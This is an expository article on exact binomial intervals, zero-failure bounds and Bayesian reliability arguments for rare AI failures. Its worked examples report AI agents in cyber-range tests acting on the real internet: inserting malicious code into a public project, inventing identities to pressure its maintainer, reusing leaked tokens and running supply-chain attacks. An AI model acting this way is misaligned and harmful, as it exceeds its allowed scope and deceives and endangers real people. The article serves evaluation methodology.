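# Exact binomial intervals and sequential tests for rare failures in machine-learning systems

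## Trials, failure rates and confidence: the basic notions

Exact binomial intervals and sequential tests are statistical methods for putting an upper bound on a failure rate when few or no failures have been observed. In machine learning, an evaluator typically runs a model many times, marks each run as a failure or not, and uses these methods to decide whether the true failure rate is low enough. The exact interval, introduced by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, gives a range of failure rates compatible with the number of failures in a completed set of runs. A group-sequential test lets the evaluator inspect the results at a few planned points and possibly stop early, while a confidence sequence provides intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

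In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 122 runs. In 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

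### Trial, failure and failure rate

Willison (2026), quoting the Institute's technical report on his weblog, gives 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 evaluation runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.156, the mean number of such actions per run. This is not a 15.6% probability of failure, because one run can contain several actions, so the mean could exceed 1. Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained at least one unsanctioned action. This proportion can be used to estimate a probability, because each run either contained such an action or did not.

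A trial is one run that the evaluator scores as failure or no failure. Its unit may be a single response, a prompt with all the responses to it, a conversation or, as here, a whole agent run. No statistical rule determines the unit, but the result is meaningless unless the evaluator states it. Agent runs can vary greatly in length. The timeline that Willison reproduces for the most serious sequence covers 34.5 hours, but that sequence adds no more to the count of failed runs than a single brief lapse would.

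Counting failures also requires a rule for what qualifies as one. Two of the 19 actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the Institute classed them as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and the task did not require them, though nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed. By OpenAI's description, neither action involved contact with a real person. A rule that counted only actions involving such contact would have excluded this run and left at most nine failures instead of ten, with no change in what any agent did.

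The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial drawn as specified ends in failure, so it depends on the specification. Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and, by subtraction, nine of the ten failures, so 21% of its runs failed. Anthropic later replayed the GitHub incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, against 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The two percentages are compatible because a run from the start of the task and a run resumed just before an attack are different trials, with different values of p. The July count also comes from a set-up that has since changed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the Institute has tightened internet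 access and added live monitoring.

### The binomial model and its assumptions

Write n for the number of trials and k for the number of failures in them. If every trial fails with probability p, whatever happens in the others, then any particular sequence containing k failures has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The number of such sequences is $\binom{n}{k}$, so the probability of exactly k failures is

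$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This is the binomial distribution. Its mean is np and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

When p is small and n large, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, and the whole formula comes close to the simpler Poisson distribution with mean $\mu=np$:

$$P(K=k)\approx\frac{\mu^k}{k!}e^{-\mu}.$$

In this approximation, only the product of the number of trials and the failure rate matters. A thousand trials at a rate of 0.2% and a million trials at 2 per million both give two expected failures, with practically the same spread around two. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to detector testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, checks the approximation in an unfavourable case, with n = 20 and p = 0.1. The table shows those values beside a case more typical of rare failures, with two expected failures throughout.

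| Probability of at most this many failures | Binomial, n = 20, p = 0.1 | Binomial, n = 1,000, p = 0.002 | Poisson, mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The binomial formula holds only under four assumptions, and the AISI count puts every one of them in doubt.

The number of trials must be fixed in advance. On 28 July an agent's use of the anonymity network Tor set off a security alert, and within an hour the Institute had stopped all the runs. If the plan called for more than 122 runs, the failures helped to determine n, which can inflate the estimated failure rate. In the extreme case, an evaluator who always stops at the first failure will always report k = 1, and the average of k/n over many such evaluations is $-p\ln p/(1-p)$. If the true rate p is 1%, this average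 is 4.7%.

Trials must also be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. In July, one agent left accounts and other material on GitHub with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. The failed GPT-5.6 Sol run also depended on an earlier one, because the agent reused an access token that, OpenAI reports, another laboratory's agent had left in public view. A later section covers a milder form of dependence, which arises whenever an evaluator collects several responses to the same prompt.

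The binomial model also assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs failed, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models together, so the pooled rate of 8.2% does not describe any of the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports similar differences in a later, fully simulated AISI experiment, where GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The rate may also vary between runs of a single model. In some of the July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope, and AISI considers that such near-impossible tasks push models towards transgression.

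The binomial model can still hold when failure rates differ between prompts. Suppose that half of all prompts have a failure rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 2%. If the evaluator picks a fresh prompt at random for each trial, every trial has a 1% chance of failure before the prompt is drawn, and the number of failures is binomial with p = 0.01. This rate is an average over the population of prompts, so a user who works only with the failure-prone half will see failures at twice that rate.

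Finally, the labels must be correct. The Institute checked the July runs with automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts, and a failure missed by both would have been counted as a success. A section below covers labelling errors.

### Where the randomness comes from

It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, given that a language model is a fixed set of numbers. Part of the answer is that the software around the model usually introduces chance on purpose. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities,

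$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and draws the next token accordingly. T is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator or the user chooses. Take two candidate tokens, one harmless and one that opens a harmful answer, with the harmless one 5 points ahead. At T = 1 the harmful token has a probability of 0.67%, and at T = 0.5 only 0.0045%, nearly 150 times less. Real failures seldom turn on one token, but the example shows why a rare-failure rate measured at one temperature need not carry over to another. As T approaches zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Repeating a prompt then yields the same text, small numerical differences in the hardware aside, and a hundred repetitions carry hardly more information than one.

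The random selection of prompts is a separate source of chance, and for a model at low temperature it may be almost the only one. Agents add another because they use tools in an environment that responds to them and can vary between attempts. For example, a web page may have changed, a server may respond slowly, or another agent may have left something behind. Repeated attempts at one task can therefore end differently. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes an AISI result in which one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10.

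An evaluator can hold any of these sources fixed or let it vary, and the choice changes what p means. If the prompt is fixed and the tokens are random, p is the failure rate on that prompt, and if prompts are drawn from a collection, p is the average failure rate over the collection. The binomial model cannot show whether the collection resembles what users will type, a problem covered in a later section.

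### Confidence, coverage and certification

The observed proportion k/n is the natural estimate of p, but it doesn't show how far off it may be. A confidence interval procedure assigns a range of rates to each possible count. Its coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the procedure, that the range contains the true p, and the confidence level is the coverage the evaluator requires, commonly 95%. Since k takes only whole values, coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every p. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, calls a one-sided bound exact when its lowest coverage over all values of p equals the stated level. For accidents and defects, he prefers such bounds to shorter intervals whose coverage sometimes falls below that level.

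A two-sided 95% interval limits the failure rate from below and above, and splits the permitted 5% chance of missing the true rate between the two ends. For 2 failures in 20 trials, Lu's exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. A one-sided interval starts at zero and puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers the upper bound to 28.3% for the same data. The upper bound is usually the figure of interest for rare failures, because a rate lower than it looks is seldom a concern.

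The upper bound also gives a decision rule. To certify a system is to conclude from the data, at a stated error probability, that its failure rate p is below a tolerated rate p0. The evaluator may certify the system when the upper bound is below p0. With p0 = 0.5% and 1,000 trials, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.47% after one failure and 0.63% after two, so the system passes with at most one failure.

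False certification means passing a system whose failure rate is p0 or higher. Under this rule, the probability is 4.0% for a system exactly at the tolerated rate and lower for a worse one. Accepting two failures as well would raise the 4.0% to 12.4%. Power is the probability of certifying a system whose rate is below p0, and it depends on how far below. At a true rate of 0.2%, well within tolerance, the power is only 41%. At 0.1%, a fifth of the tolerated rate, it is 74%, so even a system this good does not pass about one time in four. Not passing therefore does not necessarily mean that a system is bad, since there may have been too few trials to show that it is good.

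The results are quite different if the burden of proof is reversed. Lu works through a test of 20 trials in which an instrument is supposed to detect at least 95% of targets and fails only if the data contradict that claim, which requires 16 or fewer detections. An instrument with a true detection rate of 90% passes this test 87% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% passes 41% of the time. A small test can therefore easily lead to the claim "We found no significant evidence of a problem", which is of this weaker kind.

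### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

A 95% confidence level means that the procedure produces intervals containing the true failure rate p in at least 95% of repeated tests. Any single interval either contains p or misses it, and the count alone cannot show which. A pass at 95% confidence therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system is below the tolerated rate. That probability also depends on the proportion of tested systems that are acceptable.

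Suppose 1,000 systems take the test above. Of these, 900 have a failure rate of exactly 0.5%, the tolerated rate, and should not pass, while the other 100 have a rate of 0.1%. About 36 of the bad systems pass (4.0% of 900), along with about 74 of the good ones. About a third of the certified systems are therefore bad, even though the test's false-certification probability is below 5%. If the proportions are reversed, the same test passes about 662 good systems and 4 bad ones, so more than 99% of certificates are right. To state a probability about one particular system, the evaluator has to choose a prior distribution and combine it with the data by Bayes' theorem. The prior is a judgement of how likely each failure rate is, made before the test, and the result depends on it. Lu also sets out this method.

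Scholz points out that a statement such as "p is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence" contains two different kinds of probability. The rate p is the probability of failure in future operation under the same conditions, while the confidence level concerns the chance that the evaluator drew a wrong conclusion from the data. More trials or a stricter confidence level can reduce that chance, but neither changes p.

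### Small rates at scale

A failure rate can be far too low for a test to detect and still matter. At 1 failure in 100,000, ten million uses produce about 100 failures. The standard deviation by the Poisson formula is 10, so a total between 80 and 120 is very likely. An evaluator who ran 10,000 independent trials of the same system would expect 0.1 failures and would see none with probability $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%.

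Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. If each incident was a single run, the rate is about 2 in 100,000. But the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed environment open to the internet, and the 141,006 include any runs that really were sealed and so could not have failed in this way. The rate among runs with an open connection must have been higher, by a factor that depends on how many of them there were.

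## The exact binomial interval and what zero failures prove

The exact upper bounds of 0.47% and 0.63% for 1,000 trials use the method from Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). The paper includes charts for reading off an interval's limits or planning a sample size. Theirs is by far the most widely used exact interval, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), and some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage is guaranteed.

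### Collecting the rates that a test would not reject

The exact 95% interval contains every failure rate that the evaluator cannot reject after observing k failures. To test a candidate rate p, the evaluator assumes that p is the true rate and calculates two probabilities. If the probability of k or more failures is 2.5% or less, the evaluator rejects p as too low. If the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5% or less, the evaluator rejects p as too high.

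AISI's July count of 10 failures in 122 runs can serve as an example of the arithmetic.

| Candidate rate | Probability of 10 or more failures | Probability of 10 or fewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4% | 99.9% | rejected as too low |
| 4.0% | 2.5% | 99.0% | lower limit |
| 5% | 8.6% | 95.7% | kept |
| 10% | 79% | 31% | kept |
| 14.6% | 99% | 2.5% | upper limit |
| 16% | 99.6% | 0.9% | rejected as too high |

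The 95% interval therefore runs from 4.0% to 14.6%, around an observed proportion of 8.2%. In general, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve the two tail equations

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where α is the permitted chance of missing the true rate, here 0.05. Each equation has exactly one solution, because the probability of k or fewer failures falls steadily as p rises. If k = 0, no rate is too low and the lower limit is zero. If every trial fails, the upper limit is 1. For a one-sided upper bound, the evaluator drops the first equation and puts the whole of α into the second, which gives 13.5% for the July count.

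The interval misses the true rate p only when the test rejects it, which happens with probability at most 2.5% on each side. The interval therefore covers p with probability at least 95%. This holds for every value of p, so the evaluator doesn't need to know p to rely on the guarantee.

Nobody has to solve the tail equations by trial and error, because a binomial tail is also a value of the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. Imagine giving each of the n trials a random number between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and counting the trial as a failure if its number is below p. At least k trials fail exactly when the kth smallest of the n numbers is below p. That kth smallest number follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The limits are therefore beta quantiles, meaning the values below which a given share of the distribution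 lies:

$$p_L=\mathrm{Beta}_{\alpha/2}(k,\;n-k+1),\qquad p_U=\mathrm{Beta}_{1-\alpha/2}(k+1,\;n-k).$$

For 10 failures in 122 runs, the 2.5% quantile of Beta(10, 113) is 0.040 and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(11, 112) is 0.146. Scholz gives the commands for common software. In R, qbeta(0.95, 11, 112) returns the one-sided bound of 0.135, and the spreadsheet function BETAINV takes the same three arguments.

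### Zero failures and the rule of three

If no trial fails, the sum in the upper equation shrinks to a single term. The one-sided 95% bound solves $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, so

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the July runs, five of the seven models had no failures in a combined 44 runs. Treating them as one system gives a 95% upper bound of 6.6% on the failure rate. A system that fails at that rate, about once in 15 runs, would still complete 44 runs without a failure 5% of the time, so these results cannot rule out a failure rate just below 6.6%.

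The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). At n = 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, so the rule is slightly conservative.

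The 3/n bound is easily confused with two other figures. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error at the upper end, which raises the bound to about 3.69/n. Some analysts also assume that the next trial would have failed and report 1/(n + 1) as a conservative figure. Scholz calculates that this figure has only about 63% confidence as an upper bound.

Read the other way round, the formula gives the size of a test. To certify a system against a tolerated rate p0 with no failures allowed, the evaluator needs

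$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}\approx\frac{3}{p_0}.$$

For p0 = 0.001 this is 2,995 trials at 95% confidence, or 4,603 at 99%. A tolerated rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. A test can also be too small to certify any system, even one that never fails. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a manual for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of 100 trials against a limit of 3% at 99% confidence. A system exactly at the limit would produce no failures 4.8% of the time, more than the permitted 1%, so 100 trials without a failure can't show that the rate is below 3%. The test needs at least 152 trials.

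### Allowing a few failures

The zero-failure plan requires the fewest trials to certify a system, but it often rejects good systems. With a tolerated failure rate of p0 = 0.001 and 2,995 trials, a system that fails at half that rate has about 1.5 expected failures and passes only 22% of the time. A system that fails at a tenth of the tolerated rate still has a 26% chance of being rejected.

Allowing some failures helps, provided that the evaluator also runs more trials. In the Poisson approximation, the upper bound after k failures is $\mu_k/n$, where $\mu_k$ is the expected count at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

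$$e^{-\mu_k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\mu_k^i}{i!}=0.05.$$

The table gives the bound for up to three failures. The numbers of trials and the chances of passing come from the binomial formula itself.

| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for p0 = 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
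| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

Under all four plans, a system exactly at the tolerated rate passes at most 5% of the time. Allowing one failure instead of none takes 58% more trials, but it cuts a very good system's chance of not passing from 26% to 8%. A system at half the tolerated rate gains much less, because its expected number of failures grows with the number of trials. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need to allow 12 failures in roughly 19,400 trials, six and a half times as many trials as the zero-failure plan requires.

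Allowing one failure instead of none increases the required number of trials by about the same percentage whatever the tolerated failure rate. For a limit of 10%, Collins finds that 29 trials are enough with no failures and 46 with one, an increase of 59%. The evaluator has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures before the test, because extending a run after an unwelcome failure changes the error probability.

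### How far a clean result should move belief

The 5% in these plans is not the probability that a certified system is bad, which also depends on the odds before the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory, calculates how far a clean result should shift those odds. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one the system is bad and fails at rate p0, and under the other it is better and fails at a fraction r of that rate. The probability of n clean trials under the first hypothesis, divided by the probability under the second, is the likelihood ratio

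$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-rp_0}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is bad by Λ0 gives the odds after the test. Kaur sets r = 0.5, reasoning that developers most often claim in their safety reports to have halved the failure rate. For 520 clean trials and p0 = 0.001, Λ0 is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability that the system is bad from 50% to 44%.

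The evaluator needs about $\ln F/(p_0(1-r))$ trials without a failure to divide the odds by $F$. Kaur compares these trial counts with those for the usual 5% standard.

| What a clean result achieves | p0 = 1% | p0 = 0.1% | p0 = 0.01% | p0 = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is bad | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
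| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The required factor depends on how much worse it is to release a bad system than to delay a good one. If it is 100 times worse and the prior odds are even, the evaluator should release the system only if the test results lower the odds that it is bad by a factor of at least 100. For p0 = 0.1%, that takes 9,204 trials without a failure, three times the number needed to meet the 5% standard.

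These figures depend heavily on r. If the alternative is a system that never fails, r is zero and the ratio becomes $(1-p_0)^n$, which equals the false-certification probability. The 2,995 clean trials then divide the odds by 20. Against a system with half the failure rate, they divide the odds by only about 4.5, because that system would also be quite likely to fail at least once. A clean test is therefore much better at distinguishing a bad system from a nearly perfect one than from one that is only somewhat better.

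A single failure can be evidence for the better system. With 520 trials and p0 = 1%, the bad system should produce about five failures and the better one between two and three. One failure therefore divides the odds that the system is the bad one by about 7, while zero failures divide them by about 14. With p0 = 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.54. This is stronger evidence than zero failures, which divide the odds by only 1.3. Kaur calculates that for a test of this size the two results are equally strong evidence when p0 is 0.133%.

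Kaur uses the same formula to show that if an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a result with no failures cannot halve the odds for a p0 below about 0.0014%. The calculation is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. If an evaluator can generate and check a million responses automatically, the limit on p0 is ten times lower.

Evaluators can also get around the boundary by making each trial more informative. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against a bad system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is bad by 9, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at p0 = 0.1%. If the attackers would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than 8. Kaur's rates are invented for illustration. An evaluator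 would have to measure the success rate against bad systems on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and the rate against acceptable systems is harder still to estimate. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it consists of a hundred prompts that one attacker adapts step by step.

### What existing benchmarks and disclosures support

Kaur applies the calculation to eight public test suites. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 59.4% chance. At the 0.1% rate, the chance of no failures is 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12.2% on the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight suites are big enough to certify a model against a tolerated rate of 1%, but none is big enough for 0.1%.

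These figures are calculated from the suites' sizes and assumed failure rates, not measured on any model. Kaur also treats all prompts as independent, although benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. The suites differ in what they count, too. XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Still, the comparison shows that a phrase such as "no harmful outputs observed" conveys little without the number of trials. For AdvBench, it would mean an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 prompts. For 2,100 independent trials, the bound would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

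Developers have seldom published the counts that such a bound requires. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how dependent the trials were on one another. They date from 2023 to May 2025, so reporting may have improved since. Kaur also analyzes a result from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the failure rate per response remains unknown.

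### Bounding one system and comparing two

Showing that a new model fails less often than its predecessor usually takes far more trials than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Bounding a rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would require about 37,000 prompts per model.

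Comparing two systems is harder than certifying one because both failure counts vary by chance, and the difference between them has to be large relative to their combined variation. Suppose system A has no failures in 2,995 trials and system B has two in the same number. If the tolerated rate is 0.1% and no failures are allowed, A passes and B does not. But if the systems had the same failure rate, each of the two failures would be equally likely to occur in either system, and both would occur in B a quarter of the time. The test therefore supports certifying A but gives little evidence that A is better than B.

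### The limits of testing and the use of prior evidence

The growth in the number of trials as the tolerated rate falls was already a serious problem for engineers in the early 1990s. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours from critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what an observer can conclude after software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate per hour, the continuous counterpart of equal and independent trials. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the rate, the probability that the software will run for a further t hours without failing is

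$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

At $t=t_0$ this is one half, so a period without failures gives only an even chance of another equally long one. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require first observing a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of operation. Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time but not the total operating time.

An observer who tests for less than the target time needs other evidence to be confident that the system meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the goal, the observer must have believed in a median of roughly a million hours before the test began. They find that the usual sources of such a belief support only modest claims. If a development method has produced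 n successful products out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success for the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has one chance in 12 of falling short. They conclude that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Later writers often cited the paper for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford, and cheaper computers had already made very large simulated tests possible. In such tests, they pointed out, the main source of doubt shifts from the number of trials to the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs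 are correct.

The main reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance and should use what they know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues this for events that nobody has yet observed, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative". Different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers, and a cautious upper bound may mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a later calculation. However, few people can honestly state a complete probability distribution for a failure rate.

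*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a form of conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars in which the assessor states only a partial belief rather than a full prior, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

For failure-free, independent trials a simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, a value below p0. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because a clean test is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the remainder just above p0, where a clean test is likelier than at any higher rate. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is bad are then at most

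$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^n.$$

The second factor is Kaur's likelihood ratio with r = ε/p0. Suppose p0 is 0.1% and the assessor wants a 95% probability that the rate is within tolerance. If the assessor is already 80% confident that the rate is no more than a tenth of p0, 1,731 clean trials are enough. With 90% confidence the number falls to 830, and with 50% it rises to 3,270. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the rate is no more than half of p0, the test needs 3,114 trials. If the 80% confidence is only that the rate is no more than p0, clean trials don't help, because the least favourable prior then puts the good and the bad system at practically the same rate.

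Prior evidence can therefore reduce the amount of failure-free testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that an assessor who is already fairly confident in a self-driving car's safety may need only a feasible number of failure-free miles. That calculation also requires the assessor to state a minimum failure rate above zero. Without one, the least favourable prior would put all the favourable belief at a rate of zero, and a single failure would eliminate that belief because a system with a rate of zero cannot fail.

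Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to runs that may depend on one another. They found that unless an assessor has enough confidence in the system before testing begins, even favourable results eventually lower that confidence. Each additional failure also greatly increased the testing needed to support a claim.

An important part of the 1993 argument still holds. Prior confidence changes the constant that is divided by p0, but the required number of trials still grows in proportion to 1/p0. An evaluator who starts out 80% confident that the failure rate is ten times better than required would still need about 1.7 billion trials without a failure to certify a tolerated rate of one in a billion. Only a prior so strong that the test hardly matters would avoid the need for so many trials.

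Where testing on that scale is impossible, an operator can make a smaller claim first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for deploying self-driving cars in stages. Each stage relies only on a conservative probability that the cars will run without failure for a limited period. The operator keeps exposure low at first and increases it as the cars accumulate safe operation. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure for a given number of future uses.

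## How often binomial intervals cover the true rate when failures are few

The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but it varies with the true rate and is often close to 100% when failures are rare. Many statisticians consider this too conservative and prefer shorter intervals, most of which do not guarantee 95% coverage. The choice of interval makes little difference after ten failures, but when there are none, a shorter interval can reduce the upper bound by more than a third. The reduced bound can then fall below the true rate much more often than the stated 5%.

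### Why coverage jumps

A test of n trials can end in only n + 1 ways, with 0, 1, 2 or any number of failures up to n, so a method produces only n + 1 different intervals. Write $L_k$ and $U_k$ for the ends of the interval after k failures. The coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p:

$$C(p)=\sum_{k:\,L_k\le p\le U_k}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

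Coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the failure counts whose intervals contain p. As p increases, coverage drops suddenly when p passes the upper end of a count's interval, because that count leaves the total, and jumps when p reaches the lower end of another's. Between these points it changes smoothly. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives this explanation for the breaks in its chart of the exact interval's coverage for 20 trials.

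With 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% exact upper bound is 0.30% after no failures, 0.47% after one and 0.63% after two. If the true rate is below 0.30%, every possible bound is above it, so coverage is 100%. Just above 0.30%, coverage drops to 95%, because a test with no failures gives a bound that is too low, and this happens 5% of the time. Coverage climbs to 99.1% as the true rate approaches 0.47%, because tests with no failures become less likely. Just above 0.47%, it drops back to 95%, because a test with one failure also gives a bound that is too low. The jumps shrink as the expected number of failures grows, but no method that assigns one fixed interval to each count can remove them.

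### Five approximate intervals

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compared the main alternatives to the exact interval. In the formulas below, $\hat p=k/n$ is the observed proportion and z is a standard normal quantile, 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The Wald interval is the standard textbook formula. It treats the observed proportion as normally distributed and estimates its standard deviation from the data:

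$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval also relies on the normal distribution, but it tests each candidate rate p with the standard deviation that p itself implies, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Collecting the rates that pass means solving a quadratic equation, which gives

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The Agresti-Coull interval keeps Wilson's midpoint and returns to the simpler Wald form. With $\tilde n=n+z^2$ and $\tilde p=(k+z^2/2)/\tilde n$, it is

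$$\tilde p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{\tilde n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, z² is close to 4, so this is roughly the Wald interval after adding two failures and two successes to the data.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution with parameters ½ and ½, which favours rates near 0 and 1, and takes the middle 95% of the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data:

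$$\mathrm{Beta}_{\alpha/2}(k+\tfrac12,\;n-k+\tfrac12)\quad\text{to}\quad\mathrm{Beta}_{1-\alpha/2}(k+\tfrac12,\;n-k+\tfrac12).$$

Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to zero when k = 0. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the exact one.

The mid-P interval modifies the exact interval by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Its upper limit is the rate at which

$$P(K<k)+\tfrac12P(K=k)=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

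and the lower limit solves the corresponding equation for k or more failures. Unless k is very small, it nearly coincides with the Jeffreys interval.

The methods give the following two-sided 95% intervals for AISI's July runs. The right-hand column again treats the five models without failures as one system.

| Method | 10 failures in 122 runs | No failures in 44 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.0% to 14.6% | 0 to 8.0% |
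| Wald | 3.3% to 13.1% | 0 to 0 |
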